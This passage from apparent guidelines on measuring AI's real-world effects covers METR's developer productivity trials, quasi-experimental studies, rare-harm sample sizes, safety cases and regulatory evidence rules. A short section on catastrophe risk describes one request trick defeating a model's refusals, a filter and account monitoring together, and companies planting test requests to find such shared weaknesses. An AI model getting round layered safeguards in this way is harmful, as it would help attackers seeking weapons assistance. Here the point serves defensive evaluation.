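METR (2026) reports that the developers overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points on average, which implies that they believed it had saved about a fifth of their time. METR knows of no other study that has compared believed and measured effects for the same people on the same measure.

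### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no change.

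Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call these results an unreliable signal of how much AI tools now help, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. One compared working without it to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. The table lists the problems that METR (2026) reported and the direction in which each probably skewed the results.

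| What happened | Effect on the measured time saving |
|---|---|
| Developers who expected the most from AI declined to take part | Too small |
| METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more of them | Too small |
| Between 30% and 50% of developers held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI | Too small |
| Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI | Too small if they abandoned the slowest tasks |
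| Developers did other work while an AI agent ran, which made their time hard to record | Too small if they counted the waiting time; otherwise unclear |
| The quality of the code, tests or documentation differed with and without AI | Could go either way |
| Some developers took on different tasks because AI is good at them | Time saved may be a poor guide to value gained |

Holding back tasks before random assignment changes what the trial measures, although the comparison remains fair. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of a developer's 100 tasks and 50% on the other 30, for an average saving of 18.5%. If the developer submits only the first 70, even a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of 5%, which is correct for those tasks but far too low for the developer's work as a whole.

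Abandoning tasks after random assignment biases the comparison more, because the tasks completed with AI are no longer similar to those completed without it. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true speed-up. It adds that the selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. "Lower bound" is a little strong, since chance could have pushed the estimates in either direction, and a few of the problems might have too. It is easier to defend METR's more cautious conclusion that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial is very weak evidence of how much more.

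The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used the published data to explore how large the bias might be. Before each task was randomised, developers had forecast how long it would take with and without AI. AI reduced task time by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. The developer who seemed to benefit most saved 25%.

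TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing half resembled the most favourable part of the data, which raises the saving to about 20%. The calculation can't correct the bias, because nobody has data on the missing tasks, which might have shown larger savings than any in the sample. TFD also picked the one-hour threshold partly because it gave a bigger difference. Still, the calculation shows that the benefit could be substantial even when the measured average is modest.

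### Designing around refusal

METR's difficulty in running these trials gets worse as AI improves. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. At $50 an hour, METR would pay $100 for such a task with AI and $1,000 without it, but the developer would still resent doing it by hand.

METR listed six ways to continue the research. Three of them keep random assignment:

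- Shorter, more intense experiments, possibly with higher pay, would make it easier to persuade people to work without AI for a while.
- Random assignment by developer would stop people from choosing tasks with the assignment in mind, but even fewer would volunteer if they might have to give up AI for everything. It would also reduce power. If results for tasks by the same developer had a correlation of 0.2, then 800 tasks from 57 developers would be worth only about 220 independent ones.
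- Fixed tasks, set by the researchers, would stop developers from holding back the work that suits AI best. They would also be less like the developers' real work, in projects they know well.

The other three are analysis of existing records, questionnaires and tests of AI agents working alone, none of which randomises people.

METR has since tried the fixed-task design in a pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Every participant had eight hours of active work to make the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model, run faster. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

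Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing. But the pilot estimates only how much the newer model improves on the older one, not how much either improves on working without AI. It also covers one task with an easily measured result, so the 1.8 figure may not apply to the rest of a researcher's job.

Another proposal, from *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, is to keep a set of about 50 tasks and have people redo them with each new model. Experts would estimate how long each task takes without AI, for instance 80 hours to build a simple interpreter for a programming language. At roughly $10,000 a time, the study would be cheap enough to repeat often. However, if that task really took 40 hours without AI, the study would report twice the real speed-up, and adding participants would not reveal the error.

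### What people say AI does for them

Questionnaires avoid the refusal problem and cost far less than trials. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The medians for three questions about the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times.

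AI can raise speed and value by different amounts because it changes which tasks people choose. Suppose a developer used to spend a 40-hour week fixing bugs. With AI, the same fixes take 36 hours, and the developer spends the other four building dashboards that would have taken 40 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 80 hours without AI, so the developer may honestly report working twice as fast. But the bug fixes went only 1.11 times as fast, and if the dashboards are worth as much as six hours of bug fixes, the value of the week's work rose by 15%. *Task Substitution and Uplift*, a summary of METR's research on this problem, warns that gains on old tasks, gains on new tasks and gains in value can differ substantially.

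Some respondents also appear to have exaggerated. Seven reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them, and is confident that both overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. They may have corrected for a real bias, or overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI.

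Respondents recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The two groups did different work, so both figures could be right. Still, a company that wants to know whether AI saves its staff time should not rely on asking them. METR suggests surveying managers or productivity researchers instead, who might give less biased answers. That is plausible, but their answers would also need checking against a trial.

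### What random assignment cannot establish

Random assignment can show that access to AI caused a difference in the measured outcome, but a sound trial with a badly chosen outcome still gives what the guidelines call "a credible answer to the wrong question". METR's trials measured how long developers took, which matters to a company mainly if faster coding leads to more or better software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used data from 718 firms and found that AI tools raised coding productivity, but that the gains did not fully carry through to software output. With AI agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision.

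Random assignment also does not show that a result holds elsewhere. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that, if the effect of AI varied between studies as much as effects do in medicine and economics, repeats of the first trial could find anything from tasks taking 55% less time to tasks taking 193% more, even with no further progress in AI. The trial's own interval, 2% to 39%, covers only the uncertainty about the average effect under its own conditions. The wider range depends on how well variation in other fields predicts variation in this one, but it is a good reason not to assume that the 19% slowdown applies to programmers in general.

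Practitioners also noted that a trial measures how well people use AI now, while a developer deciding whether to release a model may need to know how well they will use it after two years of practice. One practitioner expected complete beginners to show little uplift, but to do much better after six months of learning about AI. Researchers could test this by training some participants first, but they would still have to guess what people will learn over those two years.

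The guidelines include a template for stating a result without going beyond the evidence. Applied to METR's first trial, it gives something like this:

For 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own mature projects between February and June 2025, being allowed to use AI tools increased the time per task by an estimated 19% (95% interval 2% to 39%). Applying this result to other developers, projects or tools requires more evidence.

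The sentence is less memorable than "AI slows programmers down", but it remains true after the tools improve.

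## Outcome evidence without a randomised trial

METR found it increasingly hard to recruit developers who would work without AI, and its options now include analysing existing records. When researchers cannot assign people at random, they can sometimes use a slow rollout, a cutoff score or a ban that left some people with an AI system and others without one. These quasi-experiments depend on an assumption about what would have happened without the system.

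### Staggered rollouts

Companies often give a new tool to some staff before others. In 2020 and 2021 a large American software firm did this with an assistant that read customers' messages and suggested replies for its support agents to send. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 of these agents, most of them in the Philippines. The firm extended access slowly because its budget was limited and only two people gave the training.

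Agents with the tool resolved about 2.5 customer problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it. But the agents who got it were already resolving 2.0 beforehand. Comparing their results before and after is also misleading, because agents improve with experience and some months are busier than others. Difference-in-differences deals with both problems by subtracting one change from another:

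effect = (after − before, with the tool) − (after − before, without the tool)

| Problems resolved per hour | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents who got the tool | 2.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| Agents who did not | 1.6 | 1.8 | +0.2 |

The first row contains the real averages. The second row splits the real average of 1.7 into two invented figures. The estimated effect is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 problems an hour, a 15% gain.

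Because agents got the tool at different times, the actual analysis compared each agent with their own earlier results, adjusting for the month and the agent's experience. It also found a gain of 0.3 an hour. Without the adjustments for individual agents and their experience, the estimate was 0.47.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, even if they started at different levels. Researchers can check whether the trends matched before the rollout, but they cannot observe what would have happened afterwards without the tool. The assumption typically fails when managers give a tool first to people who are already improving quickly. Managers chose the order at this firm, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis using the date when the tool first reached each agent's team. The estimated gain was larger, at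 0.55. A pilot that randomly chose about 25 agents to have the tool gave similar results, although the researchers compared those agents with all the others because they did not know who had been in the control group.

The assistant shortened customers' chats by an average of 3.7 minutes, from 43 minutes, but customers were no more satisfied. The study is good evidence that the assistant made staff more productive, but weaker evidence that it improved the service.

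The difference between outputs and outcomes was clearer on the petition website Change.org, which launched an AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before launching it in Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used this gap and data on 1.5 million petitions to estimate the tool's effect. The typical petition became 49% longer, and independent raters judged petitions written with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive. But the share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points (95% interval −6.4 to 1.3), so there was no sign of a benefit.

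Before the tool arrived, well-written petitions tended to do better. Afterwards, writing quality predicted success less well or even predicted failure. Corpus and colleagues suggest the tool may have improved the style without improving the substance, or that people put less effort into petitions they had not written themselves. A developer who relied on the old link between good writing and success would have expected the tool to help.

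The main comparison depends on a single control country. Anything else that changed petitions only in Australia during those eleven weeks would distort it. The researchers got similar results when they added New Zealand and India to the comparison.

### Linked administrative records

Tax and employment registers let researchers follow people for years without asking them to remember anything. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024 and linked their answers to monthly records of pay, hours and occupation. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots seemed most useful, including software development, teaching and accountancy.

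Chatbot users earned about 9% more than similar non-users if their employers encouraged chatbot use, and about 4% more if not. Both differences existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but a study without earlier records might have attributed them to chatbots. Difference-in-differences estimates of the effect on earnings and hours were close to zero and ruled out average effects above 2%. Even people who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day had no detectable rise in pay.

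Chatbots may still have been useful at work despite these results. Most users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, which might benefit an employer without raising anyone's pay.

Comparing users with non-users also misses any effect that both groups share. If chatbots cut everyone's pay in an occupation by 3%, the estimated effect would be zero because the difference between the groups would be unchanged. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for signs of this and found that the 11 occupations' share of all earnings and hours in Denmark stayed at about 20%.

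The survey could also miss people who had already lost their jobs, because it invited only people working in those occupations in mid-2024. The researchers therefore also followed whole workplaces, including staff who had left. Employment of early-career workers had fallen in these occupations, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This makes it less likely that adopting chatbots caused the fall, though firms might have hired fewer people because they expected AI to improve.

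Chatbot users did change occupation more often. Chatbots may have helped them enter new jobs, or people in new jobs may have found chatbots especially useful. The study's 2026 version uses records up to December 2024, so it is weak evidence about the effects of newer systems.

### Cutoff scores

Many organisations use a predicted risk to decide who gets help. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department used machine learning to predict each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It added a margin, usually 0.03, to the prediction and labelled the pupil high risk if the total was below 0.785. Schools were supposed to help these pupils first.

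Fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of those with the next label, moderate risk. That is no evidence that the high-risk label did harm, because the system gave it to pupils who were already less likely to graduate. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, instead compared pupils just below the cutoff with pupils just above it. A pupil at 0.784 and one at 0.786 are nearly alike but got different labels. This method, regression discontinuity, estimates

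E[Y(high) − Y(moderate) | u = 0.785]

where u is the prediction plus the margin, and Y is 1 if the pupil graduates on time and 0 if not.

The method assumes that, without the label, graduation rates would change smoothly around the cutoff. The assumption would fail if schools used the same cutoff to award something else, or if staff could move a favoured pupil's score across it.

Even when the assumption holds, there may be too few people near the cutoff for a precise estimate. The system made predictions for about 215,000 pupils whose results were known, but only 1,888 were close enough to this cutoff for the main comparison. The label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.0 to 11.6. A gain of 5 points would be valuable, but the result is also consistent with no effect. The estimate applies only to pupils near the cutoff, and the label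 might have a larger or smaller effect on pupils at much higher risk.

The predictions were good. If you picked one pupil who graduated on time and one who did not, the system would have given the graduate the better score about 80% of the time. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the state did not prescribe how schools should act on the scores or systematically record what help followed. So if the label made no difference, nobody could tell whether the help had failed or pupils had never received it.

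Perdomo and colleagues also questioned what the individual predictions were being compared with. They calculated that choosing pupils by information about their schools and districts would raise graduation rates about as much as choosing them by individual predictions. Five schools accounted for one in ten of the state's dropouts.

### Sudden loss of access

People choose when to start using AI, and those who start early may differ from those who wait, but a ban or an outage affects everyone at once. In April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for four weeks over privacy concerns. Two research teams used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a website for sharing code.

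Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, compared programmers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 people in all. Italy's ban on ChatGPT reduced a combined count of new projects, code changes and proposals by 6.4%. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared programmers in Italy with those in Austria and France. Among Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half for two working days, then recovered. This was the only clear effect among eight comparisons. If the ban had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would have been about 34%.

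The studies also disagree about who benefits from ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues found that it raised productivity most for less experienced programmers. They report that a later study by Kreitmeir and Raschky, covering four days on either side of the start of the ban, found that these programmers did better without it.

Researchers who use a ban to measure AI's value have to assume that the ban affects people only by taking the AI away. But people also look for ways round it. Italians searched more for virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, and made more use of the anonymity network Tor. Continued access through these workarounds leads researchers to underestimate the effect of losing AI, while the time people spend setting them up leads researchers to overestimate it.

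Comparing outages with normal days can also mismeasure a tool's total benefit, because using the tool can change people's skills. When the support agents' assistant stopped working because of technical faults, the agents still worked faster than before they first had it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. The comparison would therefore understate the assistant's total benefit. If people had instead lost skills by relying on a tool, the comparison would overstate its benefit.

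*Disrupted Companionship* (2026) lists events involving AI companions that researchers could study, including the closure of the Soulmate app and Character.AI's ban on users under 18. But distress after losing a companion does not show that the user was better off for having had it. Researchers can avoid some of the problems with studying such events by randomising the loss, as in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), where 625 ChatGPT users were paid to give up AI for either one day or two weeks.

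### Effects too large to need a trial

Some effects are so large and fast that bias is not a plausible explanation. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, give the example of a child with a bead stuck in one nostril. The mother closes the other nostril and blows into the child's mouth, and the bead comes out within ten seconds. If it had been stuck for two hours, or 720 periods of ten seconds, the rate of success with the treatment divided by the rate without it is

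1 / (0.5/720) = 1,440

The 0.5 replaces the zero successes beforehand, to avoid dividing by zero.

Glasziou and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that an effect is very likely to be real if this ratio is above 10 and the probability of such a difference arising by chance is below 1%. Hidden differences between groups rarely produce ratios above 5 to 10, but they can easily produce smaller ones. Studies without randomisation misled doctors about hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene, where the ratios were around 2 or 0.5.

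Some AI claims could meet this standard. Someone who has been blind for years and could not read their post alone may be able to do so within seconds of opening an app that reads print aloud. A strong claim about dangerous capabilities could also qualify. In Active Site's trial, 6.6% of novices without AI completed the core laboratory tasks. If 70% of similar novices completed them with a future model under the same conditions, few people would insist on a new control group.

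Most benefits that developers claim are much too small to establish without a randomised trial. The heart-tracing alerts in Taiwan cut deaths from 4.3% to 3.6%, a ratio of about 1.2. Glasziou and colleagues also warn against relying on individual cases for conditions that fluctuate, such as depression. People often start using a mental health chatbot when they feel worst, so many would feel better a month later without it.

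METR's developer expected a task to take two hours with AI and 20 without it, a ratio of 10, but the 20 hours was only a guess.

Passing the rule also shows only that something works. Choosing between it and a good alternative may still require a trial. For example, the blind user's app might be no better than an older reading machine.

### Harms too rare to observe easily

Suppose a company wants to know whether a safer chatbot reduces a harm that affects 10 in 100,000 people a year. Detecting a 20% fall would require following about 3.5 million people in each group for a year, according to the sample-size formula used for the Kenyan clinics. About 353 people would suffer the harm with the old version and 282 with the new one.

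| People harmed per 100,000 each year | People per group to detect a 20% fall | People per group to detect a 50% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35,000 | 4,700 |
| 100 | 350,000 | 47,000 |
| 10 | 3.5 million | 470,000 |
| 1 | 35 million | 4.7 million |

Only the largest services have the seven million users needed to compare two versions, and they would still need links to health records to learn who was harmed. Denmark has fewer than seven million people, so even a study of the whole country would be too small.

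One solution is to study people at higher risk. If 1,000 in 100,000 of them suffer the harm each year, 35,000 people per group is enough. Researchers would have to identify these people before assigning them to a version, and the result might not apply to everyone else.

Without random assignment, even a huge sample can give the wrong answer. A 20% fall from a rate of 10 in 100,000 is a difference of only two people per 100,000. If people who update their app promptly are slightly healthier than those who don't, that alone could produce the same difference.

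Investigators can also compare earlier chatbot use among people who suffered the harm with use among similar people who did not. This case-control design needs far fewer people. Its usual weakness is that people already in distress may turn to chatbots, which would make chatbots look more harmful than they are.

### Catastrophes that nobody should wait to observe

Researchers have to assess the risk of an engineered pandemic before even one has happened. The absence of one is weak evidence of safety, for the same reason that a clean benchmark result is weak evidence about rare harms. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were constant, ten years without one would rule out only yearly chances above about 26%, with 95% confidence.

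Precursor events are the failures and near misses that would come before a catastrophe, and they are common enough to count. Suppose a company receives 100 serious requests a year for help with a biological weapon. The model's refusals, a separate filter and account monitoring each miss 1 in 100. If these safeguards fail independently, one request gets past all three about every 10,000 years. But if 1 in 1,000 requests uses a trick that defeats all three, one gets through about every ten years.

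The company can test for such shared weaknesses by planting its own requests and recording which safeguards they get past. It still cannot observe whether people who get help go on to carry out an attack. A fall in precursors is a surrogate for a fall in the risk of attack, and it would be misleading if attackers had moved to another service.

Incident reports describe harms or near misses. *Real-World AI Evaluation* compares them to medical case reports. Incident reports can show how a system fails, sometimes clearly enough to fix it without a trial. The death of the infant at Penda Health, for instance, drew attention to warnings that did not always appear on the clinician's screen.

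Incident reports cannot show how common a harm is. If a database receives 20 reports one year and 40 the next, the harm may have doubled, twice as many people may be using the system, or a news story may have encouraged people to report. A report also does not show what would have happened without the AI.

Usage monitoring can supply some of the missing numbers because a company knows how many conversations take place on its service. *Real-World AI Evaluation* compares monitoring across many organisations to disease surveillance in a population. Monitoring can quickly show that dangerous requests have increased or that an update has weakened a filter. But it does not record what users do after they leave the service, and a developer cannot monitor copies of a model that people run on their own computers.

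A safety case brings these kinds of evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. A developer might claim that releasing a model will not materially raise the chance of a mass-casualty attack, and support this with narrower claims:

- The model gives novices little help beyond what they can already find, according to an uplift trial.
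- Its safeguards block the dangerous help it could give, even when skilled testers reword their requests.
- The company detects and stops people who keep trying, including testers whose attempts its staff did not know about.
- Outsiders cannot steal the model and remove its safeguards, according to independent security tests.

As in Kane's approach to test scores, each claim needs its own evidence. Reviewers can check all four claims without waiting for an attack. They cannot be sure the list is complete, because an attacker may find a route that nobody considered. The developer also has an interest in finding the argument convincing, so outside reviewers should look for missing routes as well as check the evidence for the listed ones.

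Engineers who write a safety case for a railway can use decades of records on how often brakes and signals fail. AI developers have no comparable record for new models. A good AI safety case can support the claim that the known routes to a catastrophe have tested barriers, but any figure it gives for the chance of a catastrophe, such as one in a million a year, is mostly judgement.

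## How much evidence to demand before acting

Hospitals, companies and governments often have to decide whether to use an AI system before anyone has measured its effects on people. Demanding an outcome study first can protect people from something that looks good but does harm, as the heart drugs in CAST did, though it also delays tools that work.

Trials can be slow and expensive, as Active Site's laboratory trial was. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, argue for many more trials but accept that the version being tested may be obsolete before the trial ends. Hospital trials also have to fit into clinicians' work and connect to different record systems. Investors give companies little reason to run trials, because they value a start-up more for getting a device cleared than for showing that it helps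 patients.

An old result can still be useful. For example, clinicians fully followed only a fifth of AI Consult's warnings, which is a reason to check whether they follow a newer model's advice. How long to wait for a result depends on what people could gain or lose in the meantime.

### Deploy, wait or randomise

Suppose an AI tool will reach a million patients a year. On present evidence, there is a 70% chance it would prevent 5,000 treatment failures a year and a 30% chance it would cause 5,000. The health service could introduce it everywhere at once, run a one-year trial before any wider use, or give it to a randomly chosen half of clinicians for the first year and compare the results.

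If the tool has a 70% chance of preventing 5,000 failures a year and a 30% chance of causing 5,000, using it everywhere would prevent an average of (0.7 × 5,000) − (0.3 × 5,000), or 2,000 failures a year. After a trial, the service would keep the tool only if it helped, which would prevent an average of 0.7 × 5,000, or 3,500 failures, in each later year. The randomised rollout would also prevent an average of 1,000 in its first year, because half the patients would get the tool.

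| | Failures averted over three years | Failures averted over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Use everywhere at once | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| One-year trial before any use | 7,000 | 3,500 |
| Half of clinicians in the first year | 8,000 | 4,500 |

If a newer model will replace the tool after two years, waiting is the worst choice because the year-long trial takes up half of the tool's useful life. Waiting beats immediate use only if the tool stays in use for more than 28 months, and the randomised rollout beats it only if the tool stays in use for more than 20. With a six-month trial, these thresholds would fall to 14 and 10 months. The slowness of trials is therefore a stronger reason not to hold a tool back than not to randomise its introduction.

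The ranking also depends on how likely the tool is to help and on how people weigh harms against benefits. If the tool were more likely to harm than to help, waiting would be better than the randomised rollout. If the chance of benefit were above about 83%, immediate use would be best over three years. Someone who considers a failure caused by the tool more than 2.3 times as bad as one it prevents should prefer to wait. The case for caution is stronger when the possible harms are catastrophic.

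All these figures assume the trial gives a clear answer and the service acts on it. Suppose the trial gives the right answer only 80% of the time. The service would sometimes drop a good tool or keep a bad one, and each later year would avert an average of 2,500 failures instead of 3,500. Over three years, the randomised rollout would avert 6,000 failures, no more than immediate use, and waiting would avert only 5,000.

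Whether a clear answer is realistic depends on the size of the effect. If treatment normally fails for 2% of patients, averting 5,000 failures per million patients lowers the rate to 1.5%. Under the earlier assumptions about clustering, detecting that drop takes about 450 clinicians, which a large health service could manage but a small chain of clinics could not.

The cost of the trial also matters more for a small service. In the three-year example, the randomised rollout averts 2,000 more failures than immediate use. If it cost $1.9 million, as Active Site's trial did, that would be about $950 for each additional failure averted. For a tool that reached only 10,000 patients a year, the figure would be about $95,000, even assuming a trial that small could give a clear answer.

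Randomising means that half the patients go without a tool that will probably help. This is easier to justify if the service could not have introduced the tool everywhere at once, for example because it had too few trainers. Randomising is also easier at the start, before people get used to the tool. METR's developers, for example, became reluctant to work without AI once they were used to it.

### What authorities require

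Regulators and health authorities demand quite different amounts of evidence. The table compares rules in the United States, the European Union (EU) and Britain, where the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS).

| Rule | What it mainly tests | Who has to supply the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US advertising rules | Outputs or effects, depending on the claim | The advertiser, before making the claim |
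| US clearance of most AI medical devices | Similarity to an existing device, often judged by outputs such as accuracy | The manufacturer |
| NICE's framework, for tools that diagnose | Outputs, with evidence linking them to later care where needed | The company, if an NHS buyer uses the framework |
| NICE's framework, for tools that treat | Effects on patients | The company, if an NHS buyer uses the framework |
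| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Mainly outputs, which developers use to estimate the risk of harm | The developer |

### Advertising and the Lumosity case

In the United States, companies must have evidence for factual claims before they advertise them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, applied this rule to Lumos Labs, the company behind the online "brain training" programme Lumosity. Arnold & Porter's *FTC to Lumos* (2016) reports that the company had advertised that its games could help people perform better at work and school, and could reduce or delay mental decline associated with age and serious illness. The FTC alleged that the company lacked the scientific studies to support such claims, according to ZwillGen's *Lumos Labs settles with the FTC for allegedly deceptive advertising* (2016).

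Lumos Labs settled with the FTC in January 2016. Next TV's *Lumosity Ad Claims Draw $2M FTC Settlement* explains that the judgment was for $50 million, but the FTC suspended most of it because of the company's finances and accepted $2 million. ArentFox Schiff's *Lumos Labs Settles With FTC Over Brain Training Program Claims* adds that the company had to tell subscribers about the settlement and how to cancel. The company also needed "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for future claims.

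People who practise a game usually get better at it, so rising scores would have been easy to show. But those scores are only a surrogate for performance at work or healthy ageing, just as practice scores with an AI tutor are a surrogate for learning. Under the rule, a company can advertise a benchmark score if it has the test results, but it needs evidence about people's health to advertise better health.

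This makes advertising law unusually good at matching evidence to claims, but it has limits. The FTC usually acts after the public has seen the advertisements, and Lumos had already advertised on television, radio and podcasts or streaming services. The rule also does not require a company to study effects it never mentions.

### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI medical devices through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, but does not have to run a trial to test whether patients benefit. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 668 of 691 AI devices (96.7%) had used this route by 2023. Only three went through premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

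If nobody has tested whether an older device helps patients, showing that a new device is similar to it does not show that the new one helps them. A third device can then rely on its similarity to the second, which leaves the same gap in the evidence.

Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trials of all 1,357 AI devices authorised by 5 December 2025 and linked 34 of the devices to registered trials. The main measure was accuracy or another surrogate in 28 of those trials, and a process measure such as workflow efficiency in three. Only three trials mainly measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life.

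The title's claim that only three devices were "actually tested on patient outcomes" is too strong. The researchers found registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they could have missed trials that began after clearance. They acknowledge that manufacturers may have unpublished studies, and they did not compare these devices with ones that do not use AI. But even if they missed nine in ten outcome trials, about 98% of the devices would still have no outcome trials.

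They propose three stages of evidence:

- Before clearance, the manufacturer tests the device on past data from a varied group of patients.
- Around the time of clearance, it studies safety and usability in at least 500 patients during ordinary care.
- After clearance, it runs a trial of patient outcomes at several centres, with at least 2,000 patients.

Staging the evidence lets patients use a promising device before the final trial, but 2,000 patients are too few for many outcomes. With 1,000 in each group and a usual failure rate of 2%, a trial could reliably detect only a fall to about 0.6% or lower. The number of patients should depend on the outcome and the smallest worthwhile effect, not on a fixed minimum.

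In an August 2026 study, Abulibdeh and colleagues wrote that FDA guidance recommends prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, but does not require them even for high-risk technologies. They want the FDA to require registered trials before clearance. They also want insurers to tie payment to demonstrated benefit, since insurers often cover cleared devices whether or not anyone has measured patients' outcomes. Payment rules could give manufacturers a reason to run trials without delaying a device's release.

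### NICE's evidence tiers

NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018, last updated August 2022) sets higher evidence standards for tools that pose more risk to patients. Tier A covers tools that save money or staff time, such as staffing software. Tier B covers messaging, health diaries and general health information. Tier C covers tools that inform or guide care, diagnose a condition or treat one.

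NICE applies its standard for evidence of effectiveness only to tier C tools. A tool that treats a condition needs at least one high-quality study with a comparator, ideally a randomised trial, showing better outcomes than a care option used in the NHS. For diagnostic tools, NICE accepts studies of accuracy, but warns that accuracy alone "does not demonstrate clinical utility". The company may have to link the accuracy results to research on what happens to patients after the diagnosis. This bridging evidence can come from studies of other technologies.

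Under this framework, a tool like AI Consult would probably count as one that guides care. NICE accepts several kinds of result for such tools, including accuracy, time to diagnosis and patient outcomes. AI Consult's effect on treatment plans might therefore be enough without a demonstrated benefit to patients, if researchers found that effect in a setting like the NHS.

The framework also calls for evidence from a pilot in British care for tools in every tier. For AI, the pilot can include running the tool "in silent mode", so that staff can compare its answers with local cases without acting on them. This tests the tool's outputs under local conditions but cannot show how clinicians will respond to them.

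NICE applies only 16 of its 21 standards to tools that enter programmes to gather evidence. It leaves out the standards for effectiveness and pilot results but still requires an agreed plan for collecting data. Early use can then produce the missing evidence if somebody sets up a fair comparison.

NICE took this approach in January 2026, when it conditionally endorsed eight digital tools for asthma. Their makers have three years to produce enough evidence for a full endorsement (McCarty, 2026, *NICE offers conditional endorsement for eight apps for asthma*). Three years is a long time for a product based on a fast-changing model. In the worked example, using the tool everywhere for three years and getting the study's result only at the end averts no more failures than never studying it.

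The framework is voluntary, including for NHS buyers. In 2026, NICE's *Digital health* page still directed developers to it. HTN's *Digital technology assessment criteria refreshed to create simpler more trusted pathway* (2026) reports that in February the NHS revised its separate assessment criteria for digital technology to align them more closely with NICE. In May, VODG's *Developing Evidence for Digital Technologies in Adult Social Care* (2026) announced that NICE and the health department would develop similar evidence standards for social care.

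### General-purpose models in the European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, sets extra duties for developers of these models. "Systemic risk" means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Developers must evaluate the models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attackers. Article 55 does not require them to show that a model benefits its users.

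The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice, sets out one way to comply. Evaluations under the code can examine a model's capabilities, tendencies or effects. It suggests studies of human uplift as one method, alongside question sets, benchmarks and adversarial testing, so a developer can follow the code without studying people.

The code also favours task evidence in less direct ways. Developers must define risk levels by what a model can do, although they may add other measures. Under the code, at least 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. That may be long enough to find dangerous answers, but it is rarely long enough to find out what people can do with them. Active Site's participants spent twice that long in the laboratory, not counting the time needed to analyse the results.

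Developers must still estimate the probability and severity of harm, which is a claim about effects. Without evidence from people, they have to infer those effects partly by judgement. The code requires a safety margin to account for some of this uncertainty, and it requires developers to monitor models after release.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is voluntary, but that developers who do not follow it must find another way to show that they comply. The page lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories.

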